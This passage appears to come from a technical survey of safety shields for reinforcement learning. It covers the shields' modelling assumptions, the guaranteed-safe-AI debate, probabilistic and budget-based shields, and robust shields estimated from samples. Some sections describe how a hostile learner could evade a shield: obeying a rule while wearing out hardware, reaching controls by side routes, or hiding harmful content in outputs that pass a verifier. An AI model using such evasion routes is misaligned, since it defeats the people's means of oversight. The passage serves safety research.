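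Carr and colleagues show that to keep an agent out of forbidden states, a shield needs a model of which transitions are possible, but not of their probabilities. Extra transitions in the model do not compromise safety, though they may make the shield stricter. If the model lacks a transition that the real environment has, the guarantee generally no longer holds. When the agent must also reach a target, their theorem requires the model to have exactly the right set of transitions, since an extra one might add a route to the target that does not exist in the real environment.

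The higher the maximum inflow the designers assume, the less freedom the shield leaves the learner. If they assume 3 litres per second, the valve may open when the tank holds 90 litres or less. If they assume 10, the limit falls to 69 litres, and if they assume 32, it falls to 3. At 33 no shield exists, because even at 1 litre three seconds of inflow could bring the level to 100. So the designers have to find a range wide enough to cover the real inflow but narrow enough to leave the learner something to do. An engineer can do that for a pipe, but it is an open question whether anyone can do the same for the advanced AI systems that Dickson has in mind. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called it "risible" to claim that useful models of this kind are feasible.

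Experiments with shields often provide little evidence about this, because the researchers start from a model known to be right. Pranger and Könighofer make this explicit in MiniGridSafe, the grid worlds included with their library. MiniGridSafe extends a popular set of training environments with slippery tiles, controls that sometimes repeat an action, and other moving actors. The library derives each model from the environment's definition, so the two are, in their words, "aligned by construction". In the test with the patrolling adversary, the model covers more than the environment's actual behavior, because it allows the adversary any move, while the real one follows a fixed route.

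This is a sensible way to test software and to study how shielding affects learning. If the shielded agent stays safe in the test, that confirms that the program computes a correct shield for a given model. It is not evidence of how often a model someone writes for a warehouse or a road would cover the real place.

### Reading the state correctly

The shield receives only labels, and the theorem assumes that the labelling function assigns the right ones. In MiniGridSafe this is automatic. For any other environment, users of Pranger and Könighofer's library have to write a Python function that turns each observation into values for the model's variables, rounding continuous measurements where necessary. The synthesis algorithm cannot detect a mistake in that function.

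Such a mistake can be serious. Suppose the gauge sticks at 3 litres while the tank's valve is open. The shield does not let an open valve close below 4 litres, so it overrides every request to close. The abstraction allows the level to stay the same for a second while the valve is open, so a constant reading is always consistent with it. The tank can overflow in 49 seconds, even though the range for the inflow is correct and a learner with its own working gauge asks every second to close the valve.

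The usual reply is to include the sensor's errors in the model. In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, several states can produce the same observation. Carr and colleagues let the shield keep a set $B$ of all the states the environment might be in. After an action $a$ and an observation $z$, the new set is

$$B'=\{\,s' \;:\; P(s'\mid s,a)>0\ \text{for some } s\in B,\ \text{and } s' \text{ can produce } z\,\}.$$

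The shield permits an action only if, for every set of states that could result, there is some way of continuing that is safe for all the states in the set. If the tank's gauge may be off by 2 litres either way and the shield has no other information, a reading of 93 could mean 95, so the valve may open only at a reading of 91 or below. If the valve were closed and the set contained both 1 litre and 94 litres, neither opening it nor keeping it closed would be safe, because it must open at 1 litre and stay closed at 94.

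In one of their tasks, the agent has to reach an exit while a faster robot roams the grid. The agent can see only its surroundings, but it can use a turn to scan the whole grid. At one point in an example run, the robot could have been in so many places that the shield blocked two of the four directions. The agent scanned instead of moving, which narrowed down where the robot could be.

This approach takes a lot of computation because $n$ states can form $2^n-1$ different sets. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) therefore divides the environment into parts, such as the four quadrants of a grid, and computes a separate shield for each. The agent may take an action only if all of these shields permit it. Each part also includes the states just across its border, so that its shield can block a step into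 danger there. For a maze with 257 states, this cut the computation time from 6,314 seconds to 1,504. With 401 states, computing a single shield exceeded the time limit, but computing the separate shields took 1,605 seconds.

When the model is divided, the theorem also requires every state to belong to at least one part, and each part to allow for every starting state in it. If the designers overlook a corner of the maze, the combined shield does not guarantee safety there. The paper also states that a shielded agent may break the rules if the model's transitions differ from the real ones.

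Modelling the sensor weakens the assumption about the state without removing it. The shield still needs a gauge that is never off by more than the model allows, and a stuck gauge soon exceeds any such limit. A gauge's manufacturer can usually state its error, but it is much harder to give a limit that always holds for a camera whose images go through a neural network. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses this as its example of what shielding cannot do: a shield can keep an agent out of every state marked "collision" but cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly.

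### Harms, starting states and side routes

The theorem guarantees only that the run satisfies the specification, so safety also depends on whether the specification captures the harm. The tank's three-second rule exists to limit wear on the valve. A hostile learner could obey it and still switch the valve every three seconds whenever the level allows, up to 28,800 times a day, until the valve breaks. The specification also does not rank violations by severity. In the run with the wider pipe, an engineer would have closed the valve early and accepted the wear, but the specification automaton treats an overflow and an early switch as the same error.

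Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, rank specifications from level 0, meaning none, to level 7, which would encode everything that people might want in every context. Hand-written rules for a few easily formalised properties, like those for the tank, are at level 3. The paper says that writing such rules is routine in controller design but gets harder as systems become more general. For example, a rule against a chatbot giving harmful advice would also need a very detailed world model, because whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers that designers can often mark certain conditions as off limits instead of defining human values, and that AI tools can search for cases that the rules overlook. This helps with the worn-out valve, where a limit on switches per day would be enough.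 The same reply concedes that formal specification seems intractable for the chatbot.

The induction also needs a safe starting point. If somebody switches the shield on at 97 litres, one second after the valve opened, the valve has to stay open for two more seconds and the level may reach 101. No action meets the shield's condition, so the shield has to use a fallback. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests a preset action such as braking or landing, or the safest action available. Pranger and Könighofer's library permits whichever actions have the lowest risk. This rule doesn't help in a purely adversarial model. Outside the winning region, the environment can force a violation whatever the agent does, so every action has the same worst-case risk and the shield permits them all. It is better to check before training that every possible starting state lies in the winning region,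 which the synthesis algorithm has already computed.

The last assumption is that every action passes through the shield. If the learner can reach the valve's controller over the network, or a caretaker can open a second inlet by hand, the level can rise in ways the shield cannot prevent. The designers can block such a route or treat it as part of the environment, for instance by adding the caretaker's inlet to the assumed inflow.

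An AI system that produces designs or program code might get around the check more subtly, by hiding something harmful in an output that passes. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes accepting an output only if it comes with a proof that it is the only correct solution. The system could then convey at most one bit of information, by answering or not answering. This defence conflicts with minimal interference, which leaves the learner every choice that is harmless according to the shield's model. A hostile learner can use those choices for any purpose that the model leaves out.

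### A world model outside the agent

All of these assumptions concern things that people can examine without inspecting the learner's internals. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for AI systems in general, which they call "guaranteed safe AI". It has three parts: a world model that describes how the AI system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification relative to the model or bounds the probability that it fails to. Without a world model, they argue, one can verify only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, not what those outputs cause in the world. People also have to be able to trust the model, so ideally they should be able to understand it, but the AI system itself may remain uninterpretable. Shielding divides the work in much the same way, with the synthesis algorithm and the shield in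 the verifier's role.

The paper also grades world models. Level 0 has no model, only assumptions about the world implicit in the training data. Level 1 is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, level 3 is a causal model fully audited by human experts, and level 4 is a model formally verified against the laws of physics. The tank's abstraction is roughly at level 3. It consists of a few ranges that a plumber could check in an afternoon, whereas a neural network would spread the same facts over its weights.

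*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* adds two practical advantages. The same model and specification can be reused for successive AI systems, which spreads the work of building them. Parties who do not trust each other, such as a company and a regulator, can also each check the guarantee for themselves.

To the objection that the world is too complex to model, Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least writes them down. Where human behaviour matters, they suggest allowing for a whole set of possible behaviours instead of predicting one, as a shield's abstraction does. They also argue that the guarantee can reflect doubts about the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a policy that is provably safe in the model for $n$ steps is safe in reality with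 probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n .$$

For the tank, with one step per second and an $\varepsilon$ of one in a million, the formula gives about a 92% chance of staying safe for a day and practically zero for a year. The real odds are better because most model errors would not cause a flood, but even a small chance of error at each step adds up quickly. Somebody also has to justify the value of $\varepsilon$, since the formula does not determine it.

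Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, makes a similar criticism in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds argues that the proposal has not solved the problem but "just moved it around", because its supporters must now show that the world model matches the real world. Hatfield-Dodds thinks they would do better to ask directly what could go wrong. Yet the talk's first argument, that even a small language model with a few billion parameters is far too large for formal verification tools, favours an external model. If nobody can verify the agent, supporters must either verify something around it or do without a proof.

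Moving the problem helps if the new question is easier to answer than the old one. For the tank, the original question was whether a learner would flood it in any state the learner might reach during training. The new question is whether the inflow can exceed 2 litres per second, which a person can answer with a bucket and a watch. For other systems, the new question may be as hard as the old one. Hatfield-Dodds gives the example of a proposal to require DNA synthesis machines to prove that their products are safe for humans, and estimates in the talk that this would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

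*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a cautious model would be enough. To show that a virus cannot infect people, one would check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair might let it in. This would also rule out some useful gene therapies, just as a cautious shield blocks some harmless actions. The argument has the right form, but it requires a complete list of those surface proteins and reliable predictions of how viral proteins interact with them, and the reply itself says the full scheme is beyond current capabilities.

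The two sides agree more about scope than the titles suggest. The reply recommends the approach for fields that are scientifically well understood and not chaotic, such as power grids and supply chains, and advises against it where much depends on what individual people do. Hatfield-Dodds wants formal verification to be part of a wider portfolio. They still disagree about which fields are well understood and how much of the danger from advanced AI arises in those fields.

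They also disagree about monitoring. The reply recommends watching for readings that contradict the model and switching to a backup when they occur. The commenter who called useful models infeasible thought this was an excellent idea, but said it would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. That is a mistake, because the theorem guarantees that the system is safe if the model covers the environment, and a monitor checks for evidence that the model doesn't.

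Dickson also objects that AI is likely to help most with proving theorems, while the hardest work is in modelling and specification. This applies to shields, since synthesising the tank's shield is quick but a theorem prover can't determine the pipe's width. According to the reply, AI assistants will probably help experts write the models too, provided that people can still audit the result.

The main test of these ideas so far is a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where Dalrymple worked when the paper appeared. In a November 2025 ARIA interview, the programme's leadership said it had cancelled the selection for one of its technical areas and was broadening its tools from the control of physical systems to mathematical assurance in general, including software and hardware. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, a revision in May 2026 gave more weight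 to these tools and to cybersecurity, in response to the rapid advance of AI. Under the new plan, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*, fleets of AI agents would produce formally verified work. How to model more types of systems remains one of the plan's guiding questions.

The change moves the work towards problems where a model is easier to get right, though ARIA does not present it as a concession to the critics. A program's source code is already a formal object, while a model of a tank has to be built from measurements. Even so, a proof about software covers only the software. Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance Mars lander, where the guarantee covered the onboard program but not a defective transistor in the computer or the landing itself.

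## Shields that bound a risk instead of excluding it

When hardware occasionally fails, as the lander's transistor does, a shield's designers have two bad choices. If the water tank's abstraction assumes that the valve always responds to commands, it does not cover a real valve that sometimes sticks. If the abstraction allows the valve to stick open at any time and for any duration, the environment player can always flood the tank, so the winning region is empty. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes the same dilemma for faulty sensors and actuators. As a middle course, it assigns each failure a probability and keeps the probability of a violation low.

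The models used by the shields described so far specify only which outcomes are possible. A probabilistic shield also needs the probability of each outcome, so its model is an MDP instead of a game.

### Calculating the risk of an action

Let $x_k(s)$ be the lowest probability of entering an unsafe state within $k$ steps of state $s$ that any policy can achieve. For an unsafe state it is always 1. For any other state, $x_0(s)=0$ and

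$$v_k(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,x_{k-1}(s'),\qquad x_k(s)=\min_a v_k(s,a).$$

The number $v_k(s,a)$ is the risk of taking action $a$ now and acting as safely as possible afterwards. It is calculated by dynamic programming, where each round uses only the results of the previous one, so the running time grows in proportion to the number of states, actions and steps. A shield with horizon $h$ and threshold $\lambda$ allows action $a$ in state $s$ if $v_h(s,a)\le\lambda$.

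For example, a drone might fly in a street three cells wide. Buildings line the whole southern side, so only the drone's row matters for safety. The drone can fly one cell north, east or south, but may not fly north out of the northernmost row. Each move has a 5% chance of being overridden by a gust that pushes the drone one cell south.

| Drone's position | Lowest risk within 1 step | Within 2 steps | Within 3 steps |
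|---|---|---|---|
| far row | 0% | 0% | 0.0125% |
| middle row | 0% | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| near row, beside the buildings | 5% | 5% | 5.24% |

In the near row, one gust is enough for a crash. From the middle row it takes two gusts in succession, which have a probability of 0.05², or 0.25%, and from the far row it takes three. The last column of this table is the minimum over the available moves, whose risks over three steps are:

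| Drone's position | North | East | South |
|---|---|---|---|
| far row | not available | 0.0125% | 0.25% |
| middle row | 0.25% | 0.49% | 5% |
| near row | 5.24% | 9.75% | 100% |

For example, flying east in the middle row leads to the near row with probability 5% and otherwise stays in the middle row. With two steps left, the lowest risk is 5% in the near row and 0.25% in the middle row, so the total risk of flying east is 0.05 × 5% + 0.95 × 0.25% ≈ 0.49%.

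With a threshold of 1%, the shield allows both moves in the far row, and north and east in the middle row. With a threshold of zero, it would allow no moves anywhere, so a shield that excluded the risk entirely could not exist for this street.

### Horizon, fallback and relative thresholds

Over unlimited time, three gusts in a row are certain to occur, and even the safest policy will crash the drone. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* therefore uses a finite horizon, such as the length of the mission, the expected battery life or the time a safety procedure takes. Jansen and colleagues add that errors in the model's probabilities accumulate as the horizon grows.

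A horizon can also be too short. If the shield checks only one step ahead, flying south from the middle row appears risk-free, because the drone cannot reach a building in one step. But once the drone is in the near row, every move carries a risk of at least 5%.

A gust can also push the drone into the near row, where no move meets the 1% threshold and the shield needs its fallback. If the fallback allows only the safest action, the drone flies north at a risk of 5.24%. The system keeps running, but its risk is above the threshold.

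Jansen and colleagues avoid having no permitted action by comparing each action with the safest one available. Their shield allows $a$ if

$$\delta\cdot v_h(s,a)\le x_h(s)$$

for some $\delta$ between 0 and 1. At $\delta=1$ only the safest actions remain, and at $\delta=0$ the shield blocks nothing. At $\delta=0.5$ an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one, with odd results in the street. In the far row the shield forbids flying south, at a risk of 0.25%, but in the near row it permits flying east, at 9.75%. A relative threshold always leaves the learner something to do, but it puts no fixed limit on the risk.

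### Pac-Man, a warehouse and a drone in the wind

The work of Jansen and colleagues, first posted in 2018, was an early test of probabilistic shields in reinforcement learning. They watched how the ghosts in Pac-Man moved in small mazes, sorted the observations by Pac-Man's rough distance and direction, and used the frequencies as probabilities in larger mazes. During 300 training games, the learner's results were:

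| Maze | Ghosts | Average score without shield | With shield | Games won without shield | With shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9×7 | 1 | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% |
| 17×6 | 2 | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% |
| 17×10 | 3 | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% |
| 27×25 | 4 | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% |

The shield raised the score in every maze, but with three or four ghosts Pac-Man still rarely or never won. Jansen and colleagues explain that looking ten steps ahead is not enough to keep Pac-Man from being surrounded. Treating each ghost separately may also have contributed. The shield combines the risks as if they were independent, but the best escape from one ghost may lead straight to another, and then the combined risk estimate is too low.

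In a second test, the learner drove a forklift through a warehouse with other forklifts, and the shield acted only at the crossings nearest the crowded exit. Without a shield, the learner completed 16% of its runs. It completed 31% with two shielded crossings, 59% with four and 71% with eight. Shielding more crossings made little difference, so a designer can save computation by shielding mainly the dangerous ones.

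*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* compares an absolute guarantee with a probabilistic one in two drone demonstrations. The shield against the hostile second drone gave an absolute guarantee because its model included every move that drone could make.

In the demonstration with wind, whose direction varied from cell to cell, the shields used a 20-step lookahead and risk thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05. Lower thresholds led to fewer violations in training. The zero-risk shield forced the drone to fly around a building, which lowered its final reward. The other two shields, which permitted a small risk, let it pass between the buildings, slightly farther from the walls than the unshielded drone did. With either of these, the drone learned faster and earned more reward than with the zero-risk shield or no shield, though this result comes from one map with one kind of wind.

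### Computing the shield during operation

The largest Pac-Man shield took about six hours to compute because it covered every situation in advance, including many that would never arise. In *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020) proposed computing risks only for the decisions the agent will soon face. For example, a robot in a corridor has no decision to make until it reaches the next crossing. As soon as the robot enters the corridor, the shield starts computing where the other robots could be when it reaches the crossing, and how risky each exit would then be. If another robot commits to a route before then, the shield can update these risks.

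Their extended study, *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022), tested this on a two-player version of the computer game Snake. Each snake tries to eat all the apples of its own colour first or to cut the other off. Looking up to 17 steps ahead never took more than a second. Twenty steps took up to about three seconds, and close to 30 took more than ten seconds on average, because the time grows exponentially with the number of steps. With a shield that looked 15 steps ahead, a simple Q-learning agent never lost a training game through a collision. After training, it won 96 of 100 games with the shield still in place, while an agent that trained and played without a shield won 54.

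The method suits agents that decide rarely and can wait. The 2022 study gives no upper limit on the computation time, so the agent may reach a crossing before the shield has finished. The snake in the game Snake can't stop to wait, and neither can a fixed-wing drone. If every step required a decision, there would be almost no time to compute, and the number of possible futures would become very large. Könighofer and colleagues recommend a horizon longer than the distance between neighbouring crossings, so that the shield's analysis extends past the next decision.

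### How permitted risks add up

A threshold of 5% can still allow more than 5% of runs to end in a violation. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains this with a four-step task in which the agent chooses between actions A and B at each step. A never causes a violation, and B causes one 10% of the time. The total risk may not exceed 10%, so a policy meets this limit if it takes B at most once.

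At the first step, the shield finds that B followed by three uses of A has a risk of exactly 10%, so it allows B. If nothing goes wrong, the calculation at the second step is the same, and the shield allows B again. An agent that takes B all four times breaks the rule with probability

$$1-0.9^4\approx 0.34.$$

The model and the shield's arithmetic are both correct in this example, but the calculation assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible from the next step on, and this agent does not. With the same shield, an agent that takes B once has a 10% risk, and one that always takes B has a 34% risk. Unlike in the safety theorem for the water tank, the learner's behavior here helps determine whether the system meets its specification.

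The threshold still implies a weaker bound that holds for every learner. If the shield never needs its fallback, each permitted action causes an immediate violation with probability at most $\lambda$, so the risk over $n$ steps is at most $1-(1-\lambda)^n$. With a threshold of 0.05 and 20 steps, as in the wind demonstration, this bound is 64%.

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, tested a shield that checks each step separately and allows actions up to a fixed amount riskier than the safest one. In a power-management task, an agent had to serve as many requests as possible before a battery ran out. Without a shield, an agent that ignored safety had a 47.9% probability of a violation. The shield blocked nothing, so the risk stayed at 47.9%, whether the limit for the whole run was 1%, 5% or 20%. In other tasks, the same kind of shield blocked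 every avoidable risk. Heck and colleagues conclude that the amount of extra risk to allow at each step is hard to tune.

### Remembering earlier risks

Jansen and colleagues knew in 2018 that a series of bad choices could defeat their shield. They considered judging each action by its risk if the agent made the worst possible choices afterward. In the four-step task, this would block even the harmless action A at the start, because the agent could then take B three times, with a risk of 27%. The shield would therefore allow no action at the start, even though always taking A carries no risk.

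A less drastic remedy is a permissive policy, which gives the agent a set of allowed actions chosen so that the total risk stays within the limit whichever of them the agent picks. In the four-step task, it could allow B only if the agent has not taken it before. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* objects that such policies tend to be cautious and hard to compute, and that they still count a past risk when nothing went wrong. The last objection is strange if the aim is to limit the total risk, because an agent that takes B, survives and takes it again has a 19% risk over the whole run, however the first attempt turned out. The difficulty of computing these policies is a stronger objection. Heck and colleagues note that finding the best permissive policy is NP-hard, which means no known method can do it efficiently in every case.

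Adding memory to a shield does not by itself restore every guarantee of a shield for absolute safety. Heck and colleagues prove that, for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are MDPs in which no shield can both keep every agent within the limit and leave every safe agent alone. In their example, the limit is 50%, and a fair coin sends the agent to one of two rooms, each with a harmless action and one that certainly causes a violation. An agent that would choose the harmful action in only one room, whichever it is, stays within the limit, but an agent that would choose it in both exceeds the limit.

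The shield observes the agent in only one room per run, so it has no information about what the agent would have done in the other. If the shield permits the harmful action in both rooms, the third agent causes a violation every time. If it forbids the action in either room, it interferes with an agent that was within the limit. This problem does not arise when the limit is zero, because the shield then forbids any action that can lead to an avoidable violation, whatever the agent would have done elsewhere.

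A shield therefore has to assume something about the other room. Heck and colleagues build an optimistic shield, which assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible there, and a pessimistic one, which assumes the worst. Both keep a running total along the path the agent actually takes. The optimistic shield never interferes with a safe agent, but it can let an unsafe one exceed the limit. In the two rooms, it would permit both harmful actions. The pessimistic shield always keeps the agent within the limit, but in the experiments it allowed no more than a shield that forbids all avoidable risk.

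A third kind of shield fixes which actions it permits. For example, it might permit the harmful action in the first room but never in the second. Heck and colleagues build such shields from a log of the agent's past choices. They start with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then go through the log and add each choice to the shield if the worst behaviour it would then permit stays within the limit.

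The shield can also learn new permissions while the agent is running, but it has to wait until the end of an episode before using them. If it updated at every step, it could permit the harmful action in whichever of the two rooms the coin had sent the agent to. Each updated shield would respect the limit, but together they would let the agent cause a violation in every run.

In a drone-delivery task with a limit of 20%, a reward-seeking agent had the following results:

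| Shield | Probability of a violation | Share of the agent's choices allowed |
|---|---|---|
| forbids all avoidable risk | 0% | 21% |
| checks each step separately | 24% | 100% |
| built from a log | 20% | 66% |
| extended between episodes | 16% | 54% |

The shield built from a log used its full risk allowance and permitted three times as many choices as the zero-risk shield. Such shields need a lot of data, though. In most tasks, coming close to the most permissive result took about 40,000 construction steps.

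### Giving the learner a budget

The two-room problem disappears if the agent has to declare in advance how it will divide the risk. This is in effect what Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) require in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their shield adds a number $q$ to the state, the highest probability of a violation that the agent may still incur from that point on. It starts at the limit $p$ for the whole run. With every action $a$, the agent also proposes a new budget $q'(s')$ for each state $s'$ that might follow, and the shield accepts only proposals that satisfy

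$$\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,q'(s')\le q\qquad\text{and}\qquad q'(s')\ge\beta(s')\ \text{for every } s'.$$

Here $\beta(s')$ is an upper bound on the lowest risk that any policy can achieve from $s'$, and it equals 1 for unsafe states. The first condition keeps the average risk budget over the possible outcomes from exceeding the agent's current budget. The second leaves enough budget in each outcome for at least one acceptable way to continue, so the shield never needs a fallback if the model is correct.

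In the four-step task, the agent starts with a budget of 0.1. If it takes A, it can carry the whole budget to the next step. If it takes B, the 10% chance of a violation uses up the whole budget (0.1 × 1), so it can take only A for the rest of the run. In the two rooms, an agent with a budget of 0.5 has to assign each room a share before the coin lands. It can give the first room 1 and the second 0, or the reverse, but it can't give both rooms 1.

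The agent may also choose randomly between actions, and the first condition then applies to the mixture. With a budget of 0.05 in the four-step task, it could choose A or B with probability 0.5 each.

To prove that the budget works, let $w_n(s,q)$ be the probability of a violation within $n$ steps from state $s$ with budget $q$. At $n=0$ this is zero for a safe state, and for an unsafe state it is 1, but there the budget is 1 as well. So $w_0(s,q)\le q$ everywhere. If the same holds for $n$ steps, then from any safe state

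$$w_{n+1}(s,q)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,w_n\big(s',q'(s')\big)\le\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,q'(s')\le q.$$

The inequality therefore holds for every number of steps, and a run that starts with budget $p$ ends in a violation with probability at most $p$.

The proof uses the learner only as the source of $a$ and $q'$, which can be any choices that meet the two conditions. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues state the theorem for policies that depend only on the current state and budget, but the same steps work for a learner that also uses its past. So the guarantee again holds whatever the learner does, and depends on the shield's probabilities. It applies to each run separately, so with a limit of 1%, a thousand training runs could include about ten violations.

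If $\beta$ is exact, the budget also lets the learner use the best policy that satisfies the limit. This does not contradict the impossibility proof of Heck and colleagues, because their shields rely only on what the agent does along one path, whereas here the agent must also report how much risk it would take on the other paths.

The usual dynamic-programming calculation of $\beta$ approaches the true risk from below, so stopping early underestimates it, and the agent might then keep too little budget to continue. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a variant that also approaches the true risk from above. Their bound covers the whole run without a horizon, so it can be met only if some policy keeps the total risk below the limit. In the windy street, the drone is certain to crash eventually, so the designers would have to let it land or add the number of remaining steps to the state.

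In tests on small grid worlds, a data-buffer task and a version of Pac-Man with one ghost, the limits ranged from 0.1% to 5%. The shielded learner stayed within them throughout training. It usually learned slightly more slowly than the same algorithm without a shield, because it had to learn to manage a budget as well as to act. The delay was much longer in a task where the direct route led through lava and the learner had to find a way around. Two standard methods that learn to respect a cost limit from experience also became safe, but did not reach a good reward in any of the tasks. The comparison favours the shield because it was given probabilities that the other methods did not have.

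Few designers know such probabilities exactly, and estimates from samples can be too low. *ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) keeps the budget but replaces the model with a neural network that learns to predict the cost of each action. The limit on expected cost then holds only up to an error that depends on the network's accuracy.

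## Shields whose model is learned from data or corrected while running

Every shield described so far has relied on numbers that people wrote down, such as a maximum inflow of 2 litres per second or a 5% chance of a gust. When nobody knows these numbers, designers can try to estimate them from data. The resulting shield can still have a safety theorem, but it holds only with a stated confidence, and people must supply any facts it needs that the data cannot establish.

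### From samples to a set of models

In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) start with a simulator whose transition probabilities they do not know. They try each action many times in each state, record where it leads, and work out which transition probabilities are consistent with the records. The shield then has to be safe under all of those probabilities.

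For a single transition, suppose the designers try an action $N$ times and it leads to a particular state $n$ times. The paper uses the Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard range for an unknown probability. Its lower end is the probability at which $n$ or more such outcomes would have a chance of only $\tau/2$, and its upper end is the probability at which $n$ or fewer would. The chance that an interval computed this way misses the true probability is at most $\tau$. If the outcome never occurs, the upper end $u$ satisfies $(1-u)^N=\tau/2$, so

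$$u=1-\left(\frac{\tau}{2}\right)^{1/N}.$$

With 100 samples and 95% confidence ($\tau=0.05$), $u$ is about 3.6%, so the shield has to allow for a crash rate of 3.6% even if an action has caused no crash in 100 trials. This caution is reasonable because an action that crashes 3% of the time gets through 100 trials without a crash almost 5% of the time.

An MDP whose transition probabilities may lie anywhere in given sets is called a robust MDP, or an interval MDP if the sets are intervals. The risk calculation is the same as for an ordinary MDP, except that after each action an adversary picks the worst distribution $\mu$ from the set $\mathcal P(s,a)$:

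$$x_k(s)=\min_{a}\ \max_{\mu\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'}\mu(s')\,x_{k-1}(s').$$

The shield uses the violation budgets described earlier, but checks them against the probabilities the adversary chooses. The safety proof needs only one new step. If the sets contain the true probabilities, the real environment is one of the adversary's options, so a policy that stays within the risk limit against every option also stays within it in the real environment. This again holds for any learner that obeys the shield.

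Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that the best return under the shield is at least as high as that of any policy that is safe against the whole set, up to a calculation error. As more samples shrink the set, this return approaches that of the best safe policy for the true environment.

The guarantee now combines a risk limit for each run with a confidence level for the sampling, which happens only once. If the samples were unrepresentative, the shield may be too lenient in every run that follows. With a risk limit of 1% and a confidence of 95%, the theorem only bounds the overall probability of a violation in a run at about 6%, most of which comes from the chance that the samples are unrepresentative.

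The windy street from the previous section shows the effect of sample size. Suppose the designers know everything about the street except the probability of a gust, which is really 5%. They record 100 moves and see five gusts, which gives an interval from 1.6% to 11.3%. The robust shield uses the upper end, 11.3%. With three steps of lookahead and a threshold of 1%, it permits only flying east in the far row. In the middle row, even flying north has a worst-case risk of 1.3%, so the shield needs its fallback. After 1,000 moves with 50 gusts, the upper end falls to 6.5%, and the shield permits the same moves as it would with the true probability.

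A shield that treats the observed frequency (a point estimate) as exact would get there sooner but could allow an unsafe move. There is about a 4% chance of seeing at most one gust in 100 moves. With one gust, the estimate is 1%, and the shield would let the drone fly south from the middle row at a true risk of 5%. The interval for the same data extends to 5.4%, so the robust shield would block the move.

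Real models have many unknown probabilities. If each of 1,000 intervals had a 5% chance of missing the truth, about 50 might miss it. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore divide the permitted error of 5% among all the transitions. With 1,000 transitions, $\tau$ falls to 0.00005, and the upper end for an outcome that never occurred in 100 samples rises from 3.6% to 10%. About 1,050 samples would lower it to 1%. The number of samples needed grows slowly with the size of the model, because $u$ depends on the logarithm of $\tau$, but the designers need that many for every action in every state.

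### How the robust shield compared with point estimates

The paper compares four shields. One uses the exact probabilities, one uses point estimates, and two are robust, of which only one is given the possible transitions in advance. The paper tests them on two variants each of three environments: a media-streaming buffer, a grid with bombs, and Pac-Man. The required probability of staying safe ranges from 50% to 99%, and the number of samples for each action in each state ranges from 10 to 20,000.

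Both robust shields met the required probability wherever the researchers could build them. The point-estimate shield often fell short of it with small and moderate samples, although it earned high rewards in some environments, such as Pac-Man. The robust shields earned less with few samples but came close to the shield with exact probabilities as the samples grew. In a slippery version of Pac-Man, the smallest samples left the sets so wide that no shield could guarantee the required safety.

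These safety figures are rough because the researchers used three random seeds and evaluated each policy on only 15 episodes. A single violation lowers the measured rate to 93%. A policy that is safe in only 95% of episodes would still have a 46% chance of completing all 15 without a violation, even though one of the tests required 99% safety. The experiments illustrate how point estimates fail, but the main support for the robust shield's safety is the theorem.

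### Facts the samples cannot supply

The theorem assumes that the samples come from the environment where the agent will run. In their experiments, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues took them from a simulator, where crashes do no harm. If the simulator is wrong, collecting more samples can make matters worse by narrowing the interval around the wrong value. Suppose gusts occur 3% of the time in the simulator and 5% of the time in the street. With 100 samples, the interval would probably still contain 5%, but with 20,000 it would run from about 2.8% to 3.2% and exclude the true rate. The simulator is itself a world model, so somebody still has to check that it matches reality.

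Samples also cannot prove that an outcome is impossible. Even if it never occurs in a million trials, the upper end of its interval is above zero. In one version of the method, the designers therefore supply the graph of the MDP, which lists the possible transitions without their probabilities. In the other, they supply a minimum probability $p_{\min}$ for every possible transition. If the lower ends of the intervals for the observed outcomes add up to more than $1-p_{\min}$, the remaining probability is less than $p_{\min}$, which rules out any other outcome. If an action always leads to the same state, 100 samples are enough to rule out others when $p_{\min}$ is 5%, and about 370 are needed when it is 1%, at 95% confidence for the single interval.

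Neither fact is easy to establish for rare dangers. If a valve jams once in 100,000 operations, any $p_{\min}$ above 1/100,000 is invalid, and the jam is the kind of event that a hand-drawn graph might omit. Supplying the graph is the same job as writing the tank's abstraction, since both list what can happen but not how often.

### Shields from old records

Designers who have no simulator may have records of past operation. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build an interval MDP from a fixed dataset and a known graph. They use Hoeffding's inequality, which is simpler than the Clopper-Pearson method but gives wider intervals here. The margin on either side of the estimate is

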